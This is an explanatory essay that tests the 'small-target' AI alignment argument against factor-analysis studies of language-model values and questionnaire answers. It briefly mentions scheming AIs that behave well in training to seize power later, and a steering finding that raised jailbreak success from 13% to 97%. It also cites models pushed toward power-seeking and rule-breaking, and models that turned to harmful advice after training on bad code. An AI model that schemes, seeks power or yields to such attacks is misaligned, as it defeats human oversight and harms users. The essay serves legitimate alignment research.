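# What a small number of measured value factors in language models says about the small-target argument

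## The small-target argument and what a value factor is

The small-target argument belongs to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its proponents conclude that a capable AI will probably end up with goals that humans would not accept. They reason that acceptable goals make up a tiny share of all the goals an AI could have, so an AI is unlikely to acquire one unless its training is aimed very precisely. People who discuss the argument often picture a *goal space*, which contains every goal an AI might end up with and has one dimension for each way goals can differ. The acceptable goals are a small region of this space.

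Developers build today's leading AI systems around language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing and are then trained further on the kinds of answer people want. Researchers have begun giving dozens of these models the same questionnaires and looking for patterns in the answers. A handful of statistical dimensions, called *factors*, describes much of the difference between models. If AI values vary in only a handful of ways, the target may be much larger than it looked. Whether that follows depends on what the small-target argument assumes and on what a factor is.

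### From one missing value to a small target

The best-known case for the argument's central premise is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. To argue for this, he imagines leaving one piece out of a nearly complete specification of what humans value and giving the rest to a mind powerful enough to remake the world.

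If a mind's values leave out boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. If they leave out the idea that good feelings should be about something real, the mind feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. If they leave out the value of experience itself, the discoveries are real, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

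Yudkowsky argues in a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), that an intelligent mind need not get bored the way humans do. Every efficient agent has to divide its effort between looking for better methods and using the best one it has. In his example, a machine that wants only paperclips would search hard at first, search less as the improvements got smaller, and then repeat its best method for the rest of time. Humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to leave them with that taste, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

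*Value is Fragile* states a conclusion without the full defence, which Yudkowsky writes would lead back through three quarters of his earlier posts on the same blog. Its examples make it plausible that leaving out just one value would, in some cases, be ruinous, at least if the mind pursues everything else as hard as it can. They don't show how many values are like this or how likely a mind is to lack any one of them.

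The step from there to a probability is clearer in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith describes one of the most basic worries about AI goals, which is that aligned goals (those that fit what humans want) form a very narrow class and misaligned goals a very broad one, so a developer has to manage "hitting a narrow target". He does not think this is enough by itself, since people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. The worry also needs a claim about why training will not select strongly enough for aligned goals.

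With that claim added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Goals can differ in many ways, and a trained AI could end up almost anywhere in the resulting goal space.
2. A goal is acceptable only if it comes close enough to human values in every one of the ways that matter.
3. Acceptable goals therefore fill a tiny share of goal space.
4. Unless training aims very precisely, it does not favour acceptable goals strongly enough to make up for their rarity.
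5. So, without such precision, an AI will probably acquire a goal that humans would not accept.

### Complex, fragile and small

People who discuss the small-target argument tend to conflate the claims that human values are complex, that they are fragile, and that the target is small, but some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Value complexity is the claim that no short list of rules captures everything people care about. *Value fragility* is the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly wrong values would be worth little when judged by the right ones. The size of the target is the proportion of goal space that humans could live with.

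Complexity and fragility are separate properties. A stew with forty ingredients is complex but hardly fragile, since a cook can forget the bay leaf without ruining it. A bicycle lock's combination is very simple but fragile, since one wrong digit leaves the lock shut. Fragility also doesn't guarantee a small target. Suppose that losing the value of conscious experience would ruin everything, but that nearly every goal an AI might plausibly have includes that value. The loss would then be disastrous but rare, and ruling it out would make the target only slightly smaller.

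The small-target argument combines two premises, complexity and fragility. Complexity means that values have many dimensions, and fragility means that an AI must get all of them right. Together they imply that the target is small, and a little arithmetic shows how strongly its size depends on each premise.

### The arithmetic

Start with a single dimension, say how strongly a mind dislikes repetition. In *In Praise of Boredom* Yudkowsky imagines aliens who stop being bored as soon as the pixels of a video game change shade. To human eyes most of their civilisation would be one endless repeat. He also imagines aliens so easily bored that they never play a game long enough to get good at it, and their world would look chaotic. So there is a band in the middle that humans could accept. Let *e* be the fraction of the whole range that this band takes up. (The letter has nothing to do with the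 mathematical constant 2.718.)

Nobody has measured *e*, and people would not agree on where the band ends. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that plenty of humans are happy to keep winning the same way year after year.

Now add a second dimension with the same acceptable fraction. Goal space is a square, the acceptable goals form a smaller square inside it, and their share of the area is *e* × *e*. With a third dimension the share is *e* × *e* × *e*. With *d* dimensions:

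acceptable share = *e*ᵈ

If half of every dimension is acceptable, each added dimension halves the acceptable share of goal space. Five dimensions leave 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32 (about 3%), and a hundred leave 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 8 in 10³¹. These figures can also be read as how far training has to narrow the candidate goals, halving them five times in the first case and a hundred times in the second, which gives some meaning to the phrase "very precisely".

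The result is almost as sensitive to *e* as to *d*. If 90% of each dimension is acceptable, the acceptable share of the goal space is 59% with five dimensions and about 3 in 100,000 with a hundred. If 99% is acceptable, the shares are 95% and 37%. For half of the goal space to be acceptable, humans would have to accept 87% of each dimension with five dimensions and 99.3% with a hundred. Citing a large *d* without stating *e* is therefore not enough to show that the target is small.

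The formula also rests on three assumptions, and each of them is open to dispute.

**Independence.** Multiplying the fractions is correct only if success on one dimension gives no hint about success on another. If an AI has an even chance of getting the first dimension right, and each success raises the chance on the next to 90%, the acceptable share over a hundred dimensions is 0.5 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000. That is still small, but it is about 2 × 10²⁵ times the 8 in 10³¹ that independence gives. If the hundred dimensions fall into five blocks, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the share is 1 in 32, the same as for five independent dimensions. Errors that tend to occur together are called *correlated errors*. Yudkowsky's point about boredom separates it from intelligence but doesn't settle how correlated the errors are, because a mind that picked up human sympathy might also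 tend to pick up human boredom.

The formula assumes that the *training prior*, the probability of each goal under a given training process, is uniform. A share of volume is a probability only if training is as likely to land on one spot in goal space as on any other. The volume also depends on how it is measured. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so comparing its regions requires a measure (a rule that gives each region a size) rather than a count. Stretching the scale used to record dislike of repetition changes *e*, even though the goals stay the same. Carlsmith himself doubts that training resembles a random draw, and Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the inference from numbers of goals to probabilities outright.

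The formula treats every dimension as essential, so a goal that misses on just one counts as a complete failure. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value," though more than one possible blow would do so on its own. His view therefore supports setting *d* to the number of dimensions on which a single failure would ruin the future, which may be far smaller than the number of things people care about. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he attempts a short list of such values, naming sympathy, boredom and consciousness, but calls the attempt a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. With three essential dimensions and *e* = 0.5, an eighth of goal space would be acceptable.

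If an AI can fail on any ten of a hundred dimensions and still count as acceptable, the share of acceptable AIs rises only to about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. If it can fail on any fifty, the share is a little over half. So it matters a great deal whether human values are closer to the stew or to the lock.

### What goes into a factor analysis

Factor studies of language models seem to provide a number for *d*. An invented table can show what kind of number it is. In the table, six models have rated how well each of five statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

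| Model | Refuses risky requests | Adds warnings | Corrects users | Gives own opinion | Won't help poison a reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Models that refuse a lot also warn a lot. The first two columns have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they have no such tendency. The columns for correcting users and giving opinions have a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between any column in the first pair and any column in the second is exactly zero, which would almost never happen in real data.

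The analysis starts from these correlations. The first four columns move in pairs, so two scores per model can replace them with little loss of information. One score measures something like caution and the other something like frankness. Each score is a model's position on a *factor*, a statistical dimension that summarises many answers that vary together across models.

A *loading* measures how strongly an item is related to a factor, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, refusing and warning each load 0.99 on caution and 0 on frankness, while correcting users and giving opinions each load 0.95 on frankness and 0 on caution. Squaring a loading gives the share of that item's variation that the factor accounts for. Averaging the squares over the four items gives the factor's *explained variance*, the share of the differences between the models that it captures. Here caution explains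 49% and frankness 45%, and the remaining 6% comes from the small disagreement within each pair of items.

These figures come from principal component analysis, which summarizes all the variation in the answers, whereas factor analysis models only the variation that the items share and treats the factors as its cause. In *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, a tutorial for psychologists, Fischer and Karl (2019) call the products of both methods "factors" because the two often give similar results in practice. Studies of language models also use both methods.

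The researcher chooses the labels, which the mathematics does not determine. Fischer and Karl explain that when there are two or more factors, infinitely many sets of them fit the data equally well. Each set is a rotation of the others, like turning the axes of a graph while leaving the points in place. One could describe the six models just as accurately by "caution plus frankness" and "caution minus frankness". Rotation changes what the factors seem to be about, but not how many there are or how much variance they explain together.

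All six models gave the same answer in the last column of the table, so that column has no variation to explain, and its correlation with any other column is undefined. Researchers drop such items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, for instance, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) removed every item on which all the models in their analysis answered alike. Refusing to help poison a reservoir is surely the most important value in the table, but it adds nothing to the number of factors. Finding two factors means that the six models differ in two ways, not that they value only two things.

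### How many factors to keep

A table with four varying columns yields up to four factors, and the later ones may be mostly noise. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, call how many factors to keep the most important decision in the procedure. Researchers usually base this decision on *eigenvalues*. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, on a scale where each item contributes 1. In the invented table, the eigenvalues are 1.95, 1.82, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 4.

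Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should explain more variance than a single item does. In the scree test, the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors that come before the line flattens. Both methods keep two factors here.

Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random tables. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that carry out tasks step by step, uses a demanding version, in which a factor's eigenvalue has to exceed 95% of the corresponding values from 500 simulated datasets. Parallel analysis would give no good reason to keep even the caution factor from the invented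 table. Six models are too few, because random numbers in a table of six rows and four columns routinely produce a first eigenvalue of about 2.

Real studies have more models, but the choice of rule still matters. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of answers on five-point rating scales, each with a single true dimension, and found that the usual methods very often reported more than one. Kaiser's rule did especially badly. Parallel analysis did better but still carried a high risk of overcounting in common circumstances, for example with more than eight items. Language-model studies often use such scales with far more than eight items, which is some reason to distrust a high count.

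Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, faced this problem. He gave 25 models 240 rating-scale statements about their own behaviour, and parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. He judged most of these to be small by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replication and ease of interpretation, and chose five. He then kept the 100 statements that had a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others. These decisions are reasonable, and the five factors reappeared when he split the data in half. But with *e* = 0.5, the formula gives 1 in 32 for five factors and about 2 in a million for nineteen. So a choice made for tidiness, which hardly matters when describing questionnaires, changes the size of the target by a factor of about 16,000.

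Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. One component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the first five together explained 74.0%, leaving 26% outside them. The researchers had condensed each questionnaire to a single score and deliberately set aside any other variation within it, so these are percentages of the variance in 45 summary scores. The formula for the target does not include explained variance. An essential dimension multiplies the acceptable share by *e* whether it accounts for 1% or 47% of the differences between models.

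Still, a low count would be good news if it applied to AIs' goals as well as their questionnaire answers. A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, makes a related argument that alignment would be much harder, perhaps impossible, if many separate values drove human behaviour, but that evolution prevented this by routing human motivation through a few narrow channels. At *e* = 0.5, the odds are 8 in 10³¹ with a hundred dimensions and 1 in 32 with five, and a developer with any ability to steer training could reasonably hope to beat 1 in 32. The factor studies report numbers close to five, but they count the ways in which existing models' answers differ, while *d* stands for the ways in which an AI's goals could go ruinously wrong. If *d* is also about five, is the small-target argument still convincing?

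## What the factor studies of language models found

A factor count is hard to interpret without knowing what each row of the data table represents. In some studies, each row is a separate model. In others, it is a model following a particular instruction, or a direction in a single model's internal workings. The studies also measured different things, and much of what they measured had little to do with values.

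### Human factors that do not reappear

An obvious first step is to check whether models' answers fit the factor systems psychologists already have for people. The best known is the Big Five, which describes differences in personality with five factors, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for these factors in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

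A model that fills in the same questionnaire repeatedly as itself gives nearly the same answers each time, which leaves too little variation to correlate. The study therefore had each of three models complete a 60-item questionnaire 100 times while playing different invented people, such as one who loves to hike. When humans take this questionnaire, each item loads mainly on one factor, and opposite statements load with opposite signs. None of the models produced that pattern, although GPT-4 separated opposite statements to a limited degree.

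The models also tended to agree with whatever they read, including both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". On a measure where consistent answers score 0 and agreeing with everything scores 4, GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two scored 1.5. More than a million people who took the same test online averaged close to 0.

Those three models are old, but the human factors have not reappeared in newer ones. *Personality Without Persons* covers 244 models from 49 families and uses items adapted for language models. Four of the Big Five factors merged into one. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* reports a similar result with a questionnaire on styles of humour. None of the six models he tested reproduced the questionnaire's four human factors, while subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another.

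A model's score on a human scale therefore may not mean what a person's score means. *Personality Without Persons* also reports that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

### Forty-five questionnaires, few of them about values

Plisiecki and colleagues relied on differences between models rather than role play in their main analysis. They tested 50 models, including fairly recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received one questionnaire item at a time and replied with a single number.

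The researchers classed only 11 of the 45 questionnaires under values and attitudes, and one of those 11 is about talking to oneself. The other 34 cover subjects such as anxiety, self-esteem, coping and mindfulness. The result is therefore mostly about how models answer psychological questionnaires in general.

The first component accounts for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The researchers computed only five components, which together account for 74.0%, so the number five is not a finding. The third component of a table of random numbers with 50 rows and 45 columns would also account for roughly 6 or 7%, so by the standard of parallel analysis only the first two clearly stand out.

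Condensing each questionnaire to one score also discarded dimensions. The researchers' own parallel analyses had kept 23 dimensions across the 11 questionnaires on values and attitudes, but 12 of those never reached the final analysis. These included two of the three dimensions in the Schwartz Values Survey, a standard questionnaire on human values.

The figure of 23 is not reliable either, because some of these dimensions probably overlap between questionnaires and others may be noise. Parallel analysis even kept two dimensions for an eight-item scale that its creators had described as "a valid and reliable measure of nothing".

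Plisiecki and colleagues also rescaled the questionnaire scores so that each had the same spread. A questionnaire on which the models barely differed therefore counted as much as one on which they differed widely. The 47.1% measures how much the differences line up across questionnaires, not how large they are.

The researchers call the large first component the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Part of their evidence comes from a second run, in which they told the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less on many items, including some about inner speech and empathy. The researchers scored each model on its original answers to the items where disagreement had shrunk, and this score had a correlation of 0.86 with the first component.

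Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 items for what agreeing with them would imply about a person. Items about inner life tended to go with one end of the component and items that make a person look good with the other, and the second link was stronger. Together, the six properties they rated explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component.

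A model at one end of the component tends to say it has feelings, while a model at the other end tends to deny them and give the respectable answer. Neither habit is the kind of value the small-target argument is about, since a model that denies ever feeling lonely could be either harmless or ruthless.

Models from the same company can score very differently on this component. Scores range from −10.34 to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scores 1.42 while GPT-5.4 Pro has the lowest score. On moral questions, by contrast, models do cluster by company. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies principal component analysis to models' answers about moral foundations, the basic concerns that underlie human moral judgement according to one psychological theory. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo form a group separate from all the others. The main axis tracks how much weight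 a model gives to loyalty, and the next contrasts sanctity with fairness and liberty. No one could have predicted these axes from the Pinocchio dimension. The choice of questions strongly affects which difference between models is largest.

### An early attempt to start from models' own words

If human questionnaires suit models badly, one remedy is to take the vocabulary from the models instead. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Beyond Human Norms* with a method called ValueLex. It is based on the lexical hypothesis, an old idea in personality research that the traits people care about end up as single words in their language.

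The researchers asked more than 30 models which words best described their values, wording the question in 15 ways. They varied technical settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to get 525 "respondents" from these models. The replies contained 43,884 words, and the researchers reduced these to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis grouped terms that tended to appear in the same replies, and a second procedure then regrouped the terms by similarity of meaning. GPT-4 named the groups.

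The result was three dimensions. Competence covers words such as "accuracy" and "efficiency", character covers "empathy" and "patience", and integrity covers "fairness" and "transparency". *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for comparing models' values, later adopted all three and their six subdivisions.

However, these are groups of words. Suppose every model lists "accuracy" next to "efficiency" because product descriptions usually put them together. The two words would form a group even if the models acted very differently when accuracy and efficiency conflicted. Grouping by meaning makes this problem worse, since anyone could get similar groups by sorting a thesaurus, without querying any model.

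Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also objected in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* that asking a model directly invites the answer that sounds best, and that adjusting the randomness of one model's output does not produce respondents with different values. They compared the collected words with the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and found no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism.

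Their last objection is weaker. Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Ye and colleagues found that the word groupings mostly contradicted this circle, and took this as a sign that which words appear together does not reveal how values are related. But the circle describes humans, and the reason for starting from models' own words was that models might differ from humans.

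### How the five-factor value system came about

Ye and colleagues built a replacement method for identifying values in what models write about other topics. Language models carry out most of the five-step process.

1. The researchers gathered text that models had written, mostly answers to questions where values matter, and a language model broke it into short statements that reveal a value.
2. A second model named the values behind each statement. Encouraging someone to take a challenging course, for example, counts as a sign of achievement. With the ValueLex word list added, this gave 1,183 different values.
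3. A filter merged near-duplicates and kept the more frequent name each time, which left 123 values.
4. The researchers wrote one request for advice per value with the help of a language model, put all 123 requests to every test subject, and had another model score the replies for all 123 values.
5. Principal component analysis summarised the correlations between the 123 scores.

The study's 693 test subjects are only 33 models, each tested under 21 different instructions. One instruction is the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant." The other 20 tell the model to answer as an assistant that desires something specific, such as an exciting life, obeying all rules and laws, or protecting the natural environment. So the researchers told 660 of the 693 subjects what to value.

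This is reasonable, because with only 33 rows, correlations between 123 values would be very unreliable, and assistants without instructions may differ too little to analyse. But much of the variation then comes from the list of instructions. A model told to want excitement recommends bolder choices than the same model told to want safety, so one would expect to find a factor for boldness. The list contains nothing about deceiving people or resisting human control, so it did not add variation of that kind.

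The models also come from an earlier generation. The strongest were versions of GPT-4, and the smallest had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model.

The plot of eigenvalues flattened at the fifth or sixth component. The researchers kept five factors because the values within each were consistent with one another.

| Factor | Values kept | Highest loadings |
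|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, evidence-based, logic |

Ye and colleagues kept 92 values and removed the other 31 to get clear loadings and consistent factors. Contreras pruned his statements similarly. But if we want to count the ways values can vary, a value that fits none of the five factors is evidence for a sixth.

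Even some of the values that stayed are only loosely tied to their factor. Honesty is one of the 43 values under Social Responsibility, with a loading of 0.503. The square of that loading is about 0.25, so the factor leaves about three quarters of the variation in honesty unexplained. A subject could score high on Social Responsibility and still be unusually dishonest.

The size of the first factor also calls for some caution. It groups democracy, work-life balance and accuracy with empathy. Models may really vary on all of these together, but the same scoring model rated every reply for every value. If it tends to give a kind, sensible reply high marks on every value, some of the correlations come from the scorer. In an earlier check the scorer matched psychologists' judgements about 90% of the time, which is good accuracy, but its errors could still lean in the same direction across values.

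### How well the five factors fit

Ye and colleagues tested the system in several ways, and their results are more mixed than the phrase "validated five-factor system" would suggest.

They began with confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations in the data. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), runs from 0, for a model that fits no better than one in which all the values are unrelated, to 1, for a perfect fit. Psychologists usually want at least 0.90, and many want 0.95. The five factors scored 0.68.

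This was better than Schwartz's system, which scored 0.56 with its four broad groups of values and 0.23 with all ten. But the method favoured the five factors, because the researchers derived them from one half of the data and tested them on the other half, whereas they assigned values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of wording. On a second measure of fit, where lower is better and 0.08 is a common upper limit, the five factors scored 0.12 and Schwartz's two versions scored 0.10 and 0.11. By usual standards, none of the three describes the data well, so the five factors are a rough summary that leaves out a good deal.

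Next, the researchers checked whether a model's profile on the five factors stays the same when the questions change. They measured 17 models without special instructions, once with ordinary value questions and once with prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety test designed to provoke harmful answers. The average correlation between a model's two profiles was 0.87.

The average correlation is high, but each profile has only five numbers. If nearly all assistants score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, the profiles of two unrelated models would also correlate strongly. The individual results are more informative than the average. The three models with the lowest correlations, at 0.19, 0.72 and 0.76, also had the three lowest safety scores, so ordinary questions gave the least reliable picture of the models that behaved worst under attack. A safety tester would want the opposite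 pattern, although three small models are weak evidence.

In the best-known result, a simple formula picked the safer of two models 87% of the time from their scores on the five factors, where guessing would get 50%. The same method reached 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with his ten values. The margins of error overlap considerably (±9 points for the five factors and ±15 for the four groups), so the advantage over Schwartz's system is uncertain. The formula's five weights were similar in size, so it roughly added the scores for Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality and subtracted the other two.

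However, Ye and colleagues took the value scores from replies to the safety benchmark's own prompts. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is scored as responsible and law-abiding, and the same refusal counts as safe on the benchmark. The 87% therefore shows that five numbers can summarise most of what separates safe from unsafe replies on that benchmark, but not that values measured in one setting predict safety in another.

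Finally, the researchers used the five factors as a training target. From about 16,000 pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other, they worked out which factor scores best matched the preferred replies. The best match was the maximum on four factors and the minimum on Risk-Taking. Training a model towards that target seems to have worked at least as well as training one towards Schwartz's ten values. The model was about equally helpful and a little more harmless (−1.26 against −1.40, where higher is better).

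The target sets Self-Competence as high as possible, but in the safety prediction Self-Competence was the factor most strongly linked to being less safe. The two results come from different data and may not conflict, but they suggest that even with only five factors, it may not be obvious whether to raise or lower one of them.

### Ten values inside one model

The studies described so far infer values from what models write. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal processing. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space.

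For each of Schwartz's ten values, Han and colleagues collected replies that expressed the value and replies that did not, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations as the direction for that value. They did this once for replies the model gave without special instruction and once for replies it gave when told to prioritise the value, then extracted the direction common to both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, two components explained 72.5% of the variation among the ten resulting directions.

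This pattern is real, because ten unrelated directions would spread their variation evenly, and any two components would explain only about 22% of it. The axes also form groups that resemble those in Schwartz's theory. But the analysis included only ten axes, and they came from that same theory, which already arranges human values on a flat circle. Willingness to let humans switch the model off is not among Schwartz's ten values, so it could not add a dimension.

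The result also describes how value concepts are related inside one model, not how much the model cares about each of them. A historian can know how loyalty conflicts with ambition without being especially loyal or ambitious. But the axes also affect what the model expresses, since adding a value's direction to the activations made the model express that value more. In a separate test with directions of the same kind, pushing the model towards power made it seek power more and break more rules in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and pushing it towards benevolence had the opposite effect.

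*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for personality, using a much larger set of directions. Two components explain 59% of the variation among 385 trait directions, whereas they would explain less than 1% if the directions were unrelated. One component concerns competence and refinement, the other concerns warmth, and together they closely match the two dimensions along which people judge others. This is stronger evidence that models store such concepts compactly than the result for ten values, because 385 traits leave far more room for extra dimensions. But it only concerns how a model represents personality traits, and a model could represent warmth exactly as people do without being warm.

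Han and colleagues also found that telling a model to hold a value does more than strengthen the direction the model uses when it expresses that value unprompted. The instruction adds a second push, in much the same direction whichever value it names, which seems to reflect obedience to instructions in general. When the researchers added this common push to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already instructed to comply with harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on one test rose from 13% to 97%. This finding bears on the 693 test subjects because factors that come mostly from models under instruction may partly describe how models follow instructions.

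### What the studies agree on

| Study | What it compared | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models on 45 questionnaire scores | 47.1% and 12.0% on the first two components | ways in which models' questionnaire scores differ |
| Biedma and colleagues | 197 value words from 525 "respondents" | 3 dimensions | groups of words that models use to describe themselves |
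| Ye and colleagues | 33 models under 21 instructions, on 123 values | 5 factors covering 92 values | ways in which advice changes with model and instruction |
| Han and colleagues | 10 value directions in one model | 72.5% on two components | ways in which ten value concepts differ inside the model |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | 385 trait directions | 59% on two components | ways in which trait concepts differ inside a model |

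The studies found different numbers of factors, and even those that found the same number may not have found the same factors. For example, Contreras also settled on five, but his five summarise what models report about their own behaviour. Different teams using different methods keep finding the Big Five personality traits in people, but they have not found a similarly consistent set of value factors in models.

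Across the studies, answers that could have varied in dozens of ways vary mostly in a few. This holds for questionnaires, advice and internal directions, and for models from 2023 as well as 2026. No single flaw in method explains the whole pattern, because the flaws differ from study to study.

The studies also consistently find that concepts of values and traits have much the same layout inside a model as they do for humans, but that models' answers to human questionnaires do not vary along the human factors.

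Several of the studies also find a dimension related to social approval. Respectable answers are associated with one end of the Pinocchio dimension, and the largest of the five value factors contains 43 values that few people would object to. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that larger models and models with more safety training generally score higher on socially desirable traits. In Ye and colleagues' data, Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality rise together across subjects, and all three fall as Risk-Taking rises. The values that people approve of tend to occur together, at least in what models write.

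## The case that few factors make the target easier to hit

If the values people approve of tend to occur together, a developer who gets one of them right has probably got many others right too. This is the main reason to read the factor studies as good news. Supporters of this reading can add that training does not pick goals at random, and that values with few dimensions may take fewer examples to learn.

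### A hundred values and five factors

Suppose there are a hundred values, that getting any one of them wrong would be ruinous, and that training gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, training gets all hundred right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now suppose that five factors determine all hundred values, so that a model with the right position on a factor also has the right values tied to it. If training gets each factor right with probability 0.99, it gets all hundred values right with probability 0.99⁵, or 95%. The arithmetic is the same as for shares of goal space, but 0.99 is now the reliability of training.

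The gain shrinks as training becomes more reliable. At 0.999 the figures are 90% and 99.5%, and the number of factors hardly matters.

Correlation changes how errors are distributed across models, but not their average number. If each of a hundred values has a 0.99 probability of being right, a model gets one wrong on average either way. With independent errors, 63% of models get at least one value wrong. If five factors each control twenty values, only about one model in twenty gets any wrong, but that model gets at least twenty wrong. This helps only if one wrong value is already ruinous. If humans could live with any three wrong values, independent errors would give an acceptable model 98% of the time, compared with 95% for five factors. So the argument should appeal most to people who accept value fragility, because to them a model with twenty wrong values is hardly worse than a model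 with one.

Correlation also makes errors easier to find. If twenty values always go right or wrong together, testing one is enough to check the other nineteen.

But factors describe differences between finished models, and the argument works only if they also describe errors in training. The best reason to connect the two is that the models come from companies that used different data and methods, so their differences give some idea of how training can turn out. This applies better to Plisiecki and colleagues' 50 models than to Ye and colleagues' 693 test subjects, which differed largely because the researchers had told them to. A comment under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also points to some direct evidence from experiments in which training a model to write bad code led it to give false medical advice and support Hitler.

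The assumption that five factors fix all hundred values is much too strong. More realistically, each value's error has two parts, one shared with the nineteen other values on its factor and one of its own. If both parts are normally distributed and each value still comes out right 99% of the time, the result depends heavily on the loadings.

| Loading of each value on its factor | Chance that all hundred values are right |
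|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 37% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 1 (the factor fixes the value) | 95% |

Having only five factors does very little to improve the odds of hitting the target if the most important values load on their factors as weakly as honesty did in Ye and colleagues' data (about 0.5).

### Training does not draw goals at random

Someone who finds the small-target argument convincing will also doubt the figure of 0.99, because they won't expect training to be that reliable if acceptable goals are so rare. Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that rarity is a poor guide to what training produces. They show this by applying the same reasoning from rarity to a question whose answer is already known.

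A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, *overfits* when it memorises its training examples and misses the pattern behind them. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a function can match every training example and still return anything for other inputs. Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Networks like this do learn to add, even though counting functions would lead us to expect them to fail on new problems.

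Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them can't explain why training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalise well, so ordinary training must pass near many bad solutions without ending up at one. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they generalise at least as well as smaller ones.

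Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. "A random goal" is at least as ambiguous as "a random chord" in Bertrand's paradox, a well-known problem for this principle. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how one picks the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

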